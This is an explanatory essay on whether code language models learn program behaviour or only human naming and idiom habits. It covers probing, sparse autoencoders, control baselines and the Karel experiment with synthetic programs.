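# Whether Code Models Represent More Than the Regularities of Human-Written Code

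## Code models, their training data and the competing explanations

A code model is a language model whose training data includes source code. Code models complete, repair and translate programs. Most general-purpose chat models count as code models too, since their training data mixes code with prose. Researchers who look inside these models have recovered structure that nobody put there by hand, such as the type of a variable, its role in a loop, and even values that a program would hold partway through a run. It is much less clear what this structure represents. The model may have learned something about what programs do. It may only have learned the habits of the people who wrote its training code, who choose helpful names and write the same few loops repeatedly. Some of the structure may also come from the methods researchers use to find it.

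### Training a code model and looking inside it

Training rests on a simple task. Software cuts text into tokens, short pieces such as `for`, `(` or a fragment of a long name. The model receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that really did come next, computes a penalty of −log p for the probability p that the model gave it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. In plain next-token training nobody runs the code, and being right about what a program does earns the model nothing unless it helps with the next token. (Some older code models, such as CodeBERT, fill in hidden tokens instead of continuing the text, but the point is the same.)

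The model has a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A representation is the pattern of activations that a piece of input produces, so asking what a model represents means asking which differences between inputs are reflected in its activations.

Researchers mainly use four tools to read or alter a model's activations. A *probe* is a small classifier. Researchers collect activations for many variables, label each variable (as a loop counter or not, for example) and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A flexible probe can also partly learn the task by itself, so careful studies also try random labels and untrained networks.

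A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, shallow network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that *Latent Terms* (2026) describes, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z lists the feature strengths and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from them. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises heavy use of features. Researchers then guess a feature's meaning from the inputs that activate it.

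*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, and observing the output. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, added the direction of a single SAE feature to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, while it wrote code. In one hand-picked case, the model then wrote a working search for the most frequent item instead of a stub that only returned 0. In other cases, the same kind of steering broke correct programs. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies activations from one run into the matching place in the other. If the second run's answer changes to match the first's, that place has some influence on the answer.

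### Why human code is so predictable

The suspicion that code models might live off habit is older than the models. In 2012 Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed what became known as the naturalness hypothesis: programming languages allow great complexity, but the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", enough so for statistical models to exploit. Their models were n-gram models, which do little more than count how often each token follows the few before it. They scored them by cross-entropy,

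H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise per token in bits. One bit less means that the text is twice as predictable. English started at about 10 bits with no context and levelled off just under 8. Ten Java projects came out far lower, below 2 bits in some cases, and most of the gain arrived within three or four tokens of context.

Java has a stricter grammar than English, but grammar alone does not explain why Java code is more predictable. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on the others. The model always did worse on the other projects than on unseen parts of its own, even though they all share Java's grammar. Each project has its own vocabulary and its own patterns of iteration and method calls.

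Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tested more directly whether grammar explains the repetitiveness of code. They deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and words such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions from English, leaving only the words that carry content. According to a follow-up by Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, this widened the gap in predictability between code and English from roughly 2–5 bits to 4–8. The 2018 study also gave the language model full parse trees for Java and English, so that the grammar was known in advance, and measured only how predictable the words themselves were. Java was still more predictable, so some of the repetition is the programmers' choice. The proposed reason for that choice is that code is hard to read and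 write, so people fall back on familiar forms. Legal English and language learners' essays are similarly repetitive, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

*Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (Rahman, 2018) seriously qualifies earlier findings about how predictable code is. Semicolons, brackets and other pieces of syntax make up 59% of the Java tokens in Rahman's corpus, and 40% of two-token sequences end in a separator, which is easy to predict. Without punctuation and keywords, code in seven languages was less predictable than earlier work had suggested, so syntax accounts for a good part of the headline numbers. Both results can hold, because raw figures overstate the programmer's share of the repetition, but some of that share remains when function words are also removed from the English used for comparison. Rahman also found very strong repetition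 in calls to Java's standard library. This repetition is hard to classify as choice or constraint, because a program has to open a file before reading it, whatever its author prefers.

The 2019 follow-up isolated programmers' choices by changing how code was written while keeping its meaning fixed. For example, `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` do the same thing, but programmers overwhelmingly write the first. Across 20,829 such swaps in Java, a basic model gave the original 1.68 times the probability of the swapped form, and a model that also tracked the nearby text gave it 8 times the probability. Shuffling names between variables of different types made code about a third as probable. Removing redundant parentheses made no significant difference to the basic model's probabilities, so not every choice the language allows has become a habit. Sixty people recruited online, most with some years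 of Java experience, showed a mild preference for the form the model rated more probable, choosing it 61.9% of the time.

### Four kinds of regularity

A short Python loop has all the relevant kinds in it:

```
best = nums[0]
for x in nums:
    if x > best:
        best = x
```

The variable `best` keeps the largest value seen so far. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it holds 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 after successive passes.

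Names are the first kind of regularity. A human reader can guess what a variable named `best` is for before reading the loop, and a model can do the same. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use the term "lexical information" for what the words in identifiers convey, and note that consistent renaming changes this information but not the program's behavior. They exclude programs that look up names at run time, and treat names that belong to outside code separately.

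*Idioms* are habitual ways of writing a computation. Here the idiom is to start from the first element, compare, then assign. The programmer could have written `if best < x`, or called `max`, or sorted the list and taken the last element.

*Grammar* covers what the language requires, such as the colon after the condition and the indented line below it. People invented Python's grammar too, but someone writing Python has to follow it.

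*Behaviour* is what the program does when it runs, as determined by the rules of the language. After each pass, `best` is the largest value seen so far, whatever names the program uses.

Names and idioms are conventions because they could have been different without changing what the program does. Surface regularities are patterns that a reader could detect in the text without working out its behaviour, including names, grammar and the most common idioms. These categories overlap slightly. For example, `max` is a name, but it also has a defined behaviour in Python. People also choose which behaviours to program, and none of these categories quite captures that choice. They often write code to find a maximum but rarely write loops that keep the third-largest odd number, so even a model that tracked behaviour perfectly would have learned from a human selection of behaviours.

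### What "more than the training data" can mean

A model's weights result from its data, architecture, training objective and random starting values. Every learned representation therefore depends on the data, including any representation of what programs do, so the idea that a representation exceeds the training data is meaningless if taken literally.

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, use the naturalness hypothesis to explain how a model trained only on text could learn about program behaviour. They argue that because programmers write for other programmers, a given meaning often has just one natural form, so a model that learns which forms are likely also learns something about meaning. Their toy example is a function that returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise. When the two branches are swapped and the operator is hidden,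 the model correctly fills in `!=`, although the remaining tokens are the same ones in a different order. This is hard to explain by token frequency alone, but the ability must still have come from the training data.

So a claim that code models represent more than the regularities of human-written code must specify which regularities it means. These could be names alone, names and idioms, or everything visible without working out what the program does. A representation can go beyond one of these classes but not the next.

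The *weaker claim* is that code models represent program properties that surface regularities do not account for. The much *stronger claim* is that they represent distinctions that human programmers and their code do not supply. Suppose a model identifies the variable that holds a running maximum, whatever the variable is called and whichever idiom the code uses. That would be good evidence for the weaker claim but almost none for the stronger one, because programmers know this kind of variable well. It is called a "most-wanted holder" in a taxonomy of variable roles from the psychology of programming.

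The stronger claim also makes it easy to confuse where a representation came from with whether it resembles a human concept. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) grouped the activations of CodeBERT into 350 clusters. Some clusters contained names with the same ending, such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, and 21 clusters fitted none of the predefined roles. Programmers would not use a group of names with the same ending as a concept, yet it probably comes straight from human naming habits and from the way software splits names into tokens. The chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned from games against itself and still developed recognisable human chess concepts. Whether a feature has a human name is therefore weak evidence about whether the model invented it or copied it.

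### One loop, five explanations

Vasson and colleagues report an example of this ambiguity. One SAE feature in Gemma 3 4B responds to `if x < min: min = x`, to `result = max(result, last)`, and to an English sentence about finding the lowest fares. The feature may represent a general idea of "the extreme value" across coding idioms and English prose, or it may merely respond to words for extremes, since each example contains `min`, `max` or "lowest". Vasson and colleagues caution that such examples do not establish that a feature is specific to a role.

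Editing the program is a better test than collecting examples. Suppose a readout, such as a probe or an SAE feature, marks `best` in the loop above as a variable that keeps the largest value. One edit renames `best` to `v7` throughout, and a second replaces the comparison and the assignment with the single line `best = max(best, x)`. Neither changes the program's behaviour. A third edit changes the assignment to `best = 0`, which alters only one token but breaks the search. On the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the variable now ends at 0 instead of 5.

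| What the readout reflects | `best` renamed `v7` | Update rewritten as `best = max(best, x)` | Update changed to `best = 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measuring tool | No firm prediction; depends on the examples used to fit the tool | No firm prediction, for the same reason | No firm prediction, for the same reason |
| Names | Signal fades | Signal stays | Signal stays, wrongly |
| Idiom | Signal stays | Signal fades, unless the `max` form is a second learned idiom | Signal weakens or stays, depending on how much of the pattern the idiom includes |
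| Behaviour | Signal stays | Signal stays | Signal disappears |
| A distinction of the model's own | Stays if the distinction ignores names | Depends on the distinction | Depends on the distinction; may not follow the human label |

The first and third edits are especially useful because the name-based and behaviour-based explanations predict opposite results for them. The idiom-based explanation's predictions are less clear. The `max` form is also common in human code, so a model could have memorised both forms separately and pass the second test without learning what they share. Changing the assignment to `best = 0` keeps the compare-then-assign pattern but removes the repeated `x`. Whether an idiom-based signal survives that change depends on how finely the model has learned the idiom, which nobody can know in advance.

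Most real results will be mixed. A partial drop after renaming does not refute the behaviour explanation, because `v7` is an unusual name and a sensible reader also treats names as evidence about behaviour. The size of the drop matters, as does how it compares with the drop for a classifier that sees only the text.

The first and last rows need other tests. Random labels and untrained networks are better than any edit to the loop for detecting structure that comes from the measuring tool. Edits to the loop also can't identify a distinction of the model's own. Suppose the model sorts variables by whether they can ever decrease. It would then group `best` with an ordinary counter, although the two usually have different roles. The signal would survive renaming and the `max` form but disappear with `best = 0`, which are the same results listed in the behaviour row. Only cases where the human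 label and the model's grouping disagree, such as the counter, could distinguish the two explanations.

### How much of the training code people still write

A few years ago, it was nearly accurate to call the conventions in training data human. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes The Stack v2 as the industry standard for code training data, with about 900 billion tokens in over 600 programming languages. The dataset's cutoff is September 2023, according to *BenchChecker* (2026), so it predates most code written by AI agents. As late as December 2025, *Olmo 3* (2025) reported using only naturally occurring code from GitHub in pretraining, though a later training stage added Python files that another model had rewritten, first to follow style guides more closely and then to run more efficiently.

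Newer public code is partly written by AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier trained to spot machine-written Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of those from US contributors to GitHub by December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in about 72% of projects begun after August 2025, compared with 26% of older projects. These traces show that someone used an agent but don't measure how much code it wrote. Established software seems to be changing more slowly. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted disclosed AI involvement in 5.32% of July 2026 commits (recorded changes) to the packages that other software depends on most, which is a lower bound because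 many people don't disclose their use of AI.

Model developers also deliberately generate code for training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) mentions about 800 billion tokens of synthetic code, nearly as many tokens as The Stack v2 contains. *dQwen3.5* (2026) adapted an existing model using a mixture in which code makes up 50% of the tokens, and subsets with "synthetic" in their names make up at least 20% of all tokens. No single figure covers the whole field, but it is no longer safe to assume that people wrote nearly all of the code used to train a model in 2026.

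Synthetic data complicates these explanations but doesn't overturn them. Much synthetic code begins as human code, and rewriting it to match a style guide may make human conventions more uniform. Rewriting can also add the rewriting model's own patterns, so a feature with no obvious human source may have come from another model's output. Some synthetic data also describes program behaviour directly. For *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) generated over 500 billion tokens from public code, and ran more than 1.3 million files to record how they executed. If a probe recovers program states from the activations of a model trained on such records, the model may have learned those states from the step-by-step descriptions and not from ordinary source code.

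## Whether the measuring tool supplies the structure

If a probe correctly predicts a variable's role 85% of the time, the code model may represent roles, or the probe may have learned to infer them from simpler information. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem because they return a list of features for any activations, including those of an untrained model. If the structure comes from the tool, there is no point asking whether it reflects names, idioms or behaviour, so researchers need to rule out this explanation first.

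### Control tasks and selectivity

The usual check for probes comes from research on English. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a *control task* by giving every distinct word a random tag and keeping it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. These tags follow no rule of English. A probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

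S = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose two probes each sort variables into eight equally common roles with an accuracy of 0.85. Guessing would give 1/8, or 0.125. If one probe scores 0.125 on its control task, it can't memorise arbitrary labels at all, and its selectivity is S = 0.85 − 0.125 = 0.725. If the other scores 0.70 on its control task, S = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. That probe could have learned almost any labelling of the same variables, so its accuracy of 0.85 is weak evidence of how the model organises roles. The model may still represent them perfectly well, since low selectivity makes a result uninformative rather than negative.

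In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Dropout, a common precaution against overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

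Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to tell apart.

### Why code makes probes look good

Sharma and colleagues warn that the deterministic and repetitive syntax of code can inflate a probe's accuracy. In Python, for example, the name right after `for` is nearly always a loop variable, and a name right before `+= 1` is usually a counter. A model's activations carry information about the current token and its neighbours, so a probe can get many labels right from these local cues. Names such as `i` are another cue. Loops are also so repetitive that a test program may contain a near copy of one from the probe's training set.

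The obvious control task for code gives each variable name a random role, so that `i` might always be a "flag". This catches a probe that memorises names one by one. But real roles go with families of similar names, such as `i`, `idx` and `index`, and random roles don't. A simple probe could therefore fail the control task and look highly selective, while still using names to get the real task right. This means that high selectivity isn't evidence against the name-based explanation.

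A better control tests for the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides an example, though not from code. It uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. A stricter one shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between each label and its activation.

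At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 real probes beat the stricter control. The average margin was 0.284 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 on a Qwen model with 7 billion. (These are differences in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5.)

A study of variable roles could shuffle the labels among variables that share a name or a grammatical position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that `i` is usually a counter. If a probe trained on the true labels does better, the name alone can't explain the difference.

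Researchers also dispute what a control score measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on a random-tag control, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, which would make it the worst probe, but the study's other tests pointed the other way. The study therefore questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's contribution. This seems right to me as far as it goes, because activations that make words easy to identify also make random tags easy to memorise, so the score depends on both the probe and the model.

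*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorised labels take many bits to transmit, so a flexible probe gains little from memorising, and researchers don't have to tune it until it looks selective. Researchers still use selectivity for code models, for example in TypeProbe, a study of variable types.

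### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

SAEs learn without labels, so researchers have no labels to randomise, but they can randomise the model instead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights were random. Only some of these versions kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token). As a minimum baseline, they also ran the trained model on fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

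They scored the SAEs by *automatic interpretability*. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. It then receives passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on those tokens. A good score means the description predicts where the feature is active.

In many settings, SAEs on random models scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones. For the largest Pythia model, the curves for random and trained models overlapped, while the noise condition stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained was wider for small models.

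An SAE can find readable features in a network with random weights because the input already has structure. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros that records which few things are present, and D holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still find it. Real networks do more than a single multiplication, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this explains. But the explanation fits their measure of how many different tokens activate each feature. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

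Tokens such as `return` and `self` are very common in code, so an SAE on an untrained model could easily produce a clear "return statement" feature.

Defenders of SAEs have mostly accepted the result and disputed what follows from it. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blames the evaluation method and bets that features from random networks are much worse. Another points out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, which would raise the scores of random models. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training adds structure beyond the distribution of tokens. Heap and colleagues don't really disagree. They explicitly avoid claiming that SAEs find nothing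 more in trained models than in random ones, and say only that the average score doesn't show a difference.

Other methods pass the same test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in a model's activation dimensions, without an SAE, and repeated the search on randomly initialised models. It detected none of its 175 candidate features in an untrained Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B. Since methods can pass a control that uses untrained networks, there is little reason to omit it.

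### Partly random autoencoders

Another control leaves the language model unchanged and deliberately weakens the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data so that they knew which features an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared in roughly one point in 16, others in one in 300,000. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly the right number of features and the right sparsity.

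All four SAEs' reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered 3 out of 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations come close to the same point, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

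Because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with versions in which one part was kept at or near random values. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline froze the encoder, another froze the decoder, and a third let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start.

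| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: how well one feature detects a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: changing one fact about a thing but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The sparse-probing concepts include the programming language of a text. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often correlate with such a concept by chance.

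These headline figures make the baselines look somewhat better than they are, because the baseline scores come from two different decoders. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the slightly movable decoder scored 0.66 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

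"Slightly movable" also understates how far the directions could move. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen target at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the rule left a lot of room for learning. But tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the causal-editing score only to 0.68, so the extra freedom can't be the whole explanation. The safest reading is that much of an SAE's score on these benchmarks doesn't depend on finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

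### The case for sparse autoencoders

The best positive evidence comes from comparing separately trained SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that if a model's representations are sums of a few basic features, then SAEs should recover the most common ones first and keep them as the SAE grows. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

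This partly fits the artificial-data result, where SAEs also found the common features and missed the rare ones. But those SAEs had room for all 3,200 directions, so lack of space doesn't explain what they missed. For code, the rare features may be the interesting ones. A feature for a variable that keeps the third-largest odd number will be rarer than one for `return`.

Agreement between runs also helps to sort features within one SAE. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer with different random starting values. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and 38.9% of their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Stability does not prove abstraction,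 since some stable features still respond to a single word. Unstable features are not always noise either, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, though each SAE divided that region differently.

Other work questions the benchmarks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench, a test in which SAEs steered models worse than simple baselines did. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the most widely used set of SAE tests and concluded that two of its measures should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers assume. The audit supports the complaint that poor evaluation produced some of the negative results about SAEs, but it equally weakens any positive results that rest on the same scores.

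### Labels that people choose in advance

Even a flawless probe detects only the distinctions researchers train it to detect. If they label variables with eight roles, the probe sorts variables into those eight roles, and a ninth grouping that the model uses will show up as errors or not at all. Probes trained on human labels can therefore support the weaker claim, that models represent properties which surface regularities don't account for, but they can't establish the stronger claim because every distinction they test comes from a person.

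SAEs are trained without human categories, but those categories return when someone describes the features. A language model asked what a set of passages has in common will answer with a phrase that people already use. It might label a feature for variables that never decrease "counter", because most of the examples happen to be counters.

A good description can also be too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages. People mostly found the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that descriptions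 based on active passages don't reveal what a feature does inside the model. They interpreted features from the model's weights instead, then removed features to see what changed. By their criteria, only about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models pointed to a coherent group of output tokens. The exact share depends on thresholds they set, but the result is a reason to doubt that every feature has a clear meaning.

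### Clustering first and labelling afterwards

Code Concept Analysis (CoCoA), the method behind Sharma and colleagues' clusters, groups activations before labelling them, which reverses the usual order. It runs 30,000 code snippets through a model, collects the activations for each token, and groups similar activations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A parser then supplies grammatical categories, and a language model suggests what the tokens in each cluster do. Because no list of roles guides the clustering, the method can find groups that nobody thought to look for.

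Human choices still affect the results at several points. Sharma and colleagues set the number of clusters at 350 by hand because they found no clear natural number. They dropped tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and `;`, because these swamped the clusters. They then reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 standard tags. This makes the results easier to compare, but it is also the step most likely to erase an unfamiliar distinction, because it either merges an unusual label into a familiar tag or drops it.

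Close agreement with human categories is also hard to interpret. In CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a grammatical category, meaning that at least 90% of the tokens in each shared that category. But a token such as `public` or `private` nearly always has the same grammatical category wherever it appears, so grouping tokens by identity alone would also produce many matches. K-means would return 350 clusters from an untrained network too, and only a comparison with such a network could show how much of the match depends on training.

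Clustering first keeps human labels out of the search, but interpreting the clusters still relies on them. The 21 clusters with an unclear role are the most obvious candidates for distinctions of the model's own, but they could equally be artifacts of asking for 350 clusters instead of 300, or groups whose purpose the labelling model failed to spot. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the same clusters reappear with a different number of clusters and a different random start, and whether changing the activations along them alters the model's output consistently.

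### Controls for a convincing study

Suppose a study reports that a code model represents variables that keep the largest value seen so far. Depending on the tool, it would need most of these controls:

| Control | What it can expose | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Random role for each variable name | A probe that memorises names | Cues from similar names or fixed positions |
| Roles shuffled among variables with the same name or position | A probe that relies on that name or position | Other cues in the nearby code |
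| Same tool on an untrained model | Structure already present in the tokens or architecture | Naming habits and idioms learned in training |
| SAE with a frozen random part | A benchmark that barely rewards learned features | Features that are learned but superficial |
| Several random starts for the tool | Features that depend on one run | Stable single-token features |
| New examples chosen without the tool | A description broader than the feature | A human category that only roughly fits |

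The comparisons are fair only if the real tool and its control get the same data, settings and tuning. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend looking at the gap on each measure separately, since an SAE can clearly beat a random baseline at reconstruction but only match it at causal editing. The size of the gap matters more than whether one exists, because with enough test programs even a half-point advantage over an untrained model becomes statistically significant.

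An untrained model has learned neither naming habits nor what programs do, so a probe that does better on a trained model than on an untrained one doesn't show which of the two the trained model has learned. Telling them apart requires other comparisons, such as with a classifier that sees only the program text or with a probe trained on program states computed under altered language rules.

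## Models trained on programs without human conventions

Human-written code mixes names, idioms and behaviour, so researchers who find structure in a model trained on it have to guess which of the three produced that structure. They can avoid this problem by generating the training programs at random. Such programs don't reflect human preferences for certain names or loops, and the researchers know which regularities the corpus contains because they wrote the generator. If a model trained only on these programs still learns to represent what they do, human convention can't be the reason.

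### The Karel experiment

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) ran this test with Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s whose programs steer a robot around a grid. The study used 8 × 8 grids containing obstacles and markers, and a version of Karel reduced to five operations. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker. The programs have no loops, conditionals or variables, so each one is a list of operations, and each operation leads to exactly one new state.

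The corpus contains 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations. Jin and Rinard ran each program on five random grids. They then wrote the five input grids and their outputs as text, one token per square, followed by the program, and left out the intermediate states. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token in this text. The model had not been trained on English or Python, so `move` was as arbitrary as any other token.

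In the test, the model receives five new pairs of input and output grids and continues the text with a program. The program counts as correct if it turns every input into its output. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

To look for the missing states, Jin and Rinard ran each program as the model wrote it and recorded where the robot was after every operation. They then trained probes to predict three things from the model's activations: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Their main measure, *semantic content*, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

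C = (a_position × a_direction × a_obstacle)^(1/3).

C can be fairly high even when a probe predicts one feature poorly. For the state after one operation, for example, a linear probe scored 85.0% on position, 46.7% on direction and 73.7% on obstacles, which gives a C of about 66.4%.

Training went through three phases. In the first half, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, the model's programs were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. At one point it produced nine `pickMarker` operations whatever the grids showed. In the third quarter (syntax acquisition), the programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter (semantics acquisition), variety stayed level while accuracy rose above 90%.

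The probes' scores were lowest in the middle phase and rose steadily in the last one. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's semantic content accounted for about 90% of the variation in the model's accuracy (R² = 0.904). This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

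### A record of the program or a model of the robot

One objection is that the probe might compute the program states itself instead of reading them from the activations. The activations could contain just a record of the input grid and the operations so far, and the probe, which is trained on the correct states, could learn to execute those operations. Jin and Rinard call this the *syntactic record* hypothesis. A control task with random labels can't test it, because random labels also remove the step-by-step structure that such a probe would use.

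The researchers re-ran the same programs under two alternative sets of rules and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. The *flipped* rules swap `turnRight` and `turnLeft`. The *adversarial* rules change all five commands: `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right.

Take the program `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`, with the robot at (0,0) facing north and nothing in its way:

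| After | Original rules | Flipped rules | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0,0), east | (0,0), west | (0,1), north |
| `move` | (1,0), east | (−1,0), west | (0,1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1,0), north | (−1,0), north | (0,1), north |

If the activations contain only a list of operations, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones, because the list is equally useful under any of these rules. If the activations contain the robot's actual state, the new probes should do worse, because they have to convert it into a different state.

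These are the semantic content scores for the current state, which Jin and Rinard define as the state after the operation that the model is about to write:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the altered rules, and worst under the adversarial ones, as Jin and Rinard predicted. The gap between the original and flipped rules was also close to zero during the babbling stage, when the model had presumably learned nothing about the rules. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of syntax.

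### How much the small gaps prove

The strongest probe loses only 1.7 points under the flipped rules. One explanation is that the activations contain the robot's true state and the probe converts it to the flipped one, which is easy when no obstacles interfere. Another is that the probe mostly executes a record of the program and uses a little information from other sources. The 1.7-point loss doesn't show which explanation is right.

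The adversarial gap is larger, at 6.2 points, but it shrinks to 3.2 points for the state one step earlier, which depends only on operations already in the text. For that earlier state, the two-layer probe scores 82.5% under rules the model never encountered. The robot's true state provides little information about where the adversarial rules would have taken it, so the probe probably relies on the operations themselves. This suggests that the activations contain a record of the program, but it doesn't establish whether they also contain the state.

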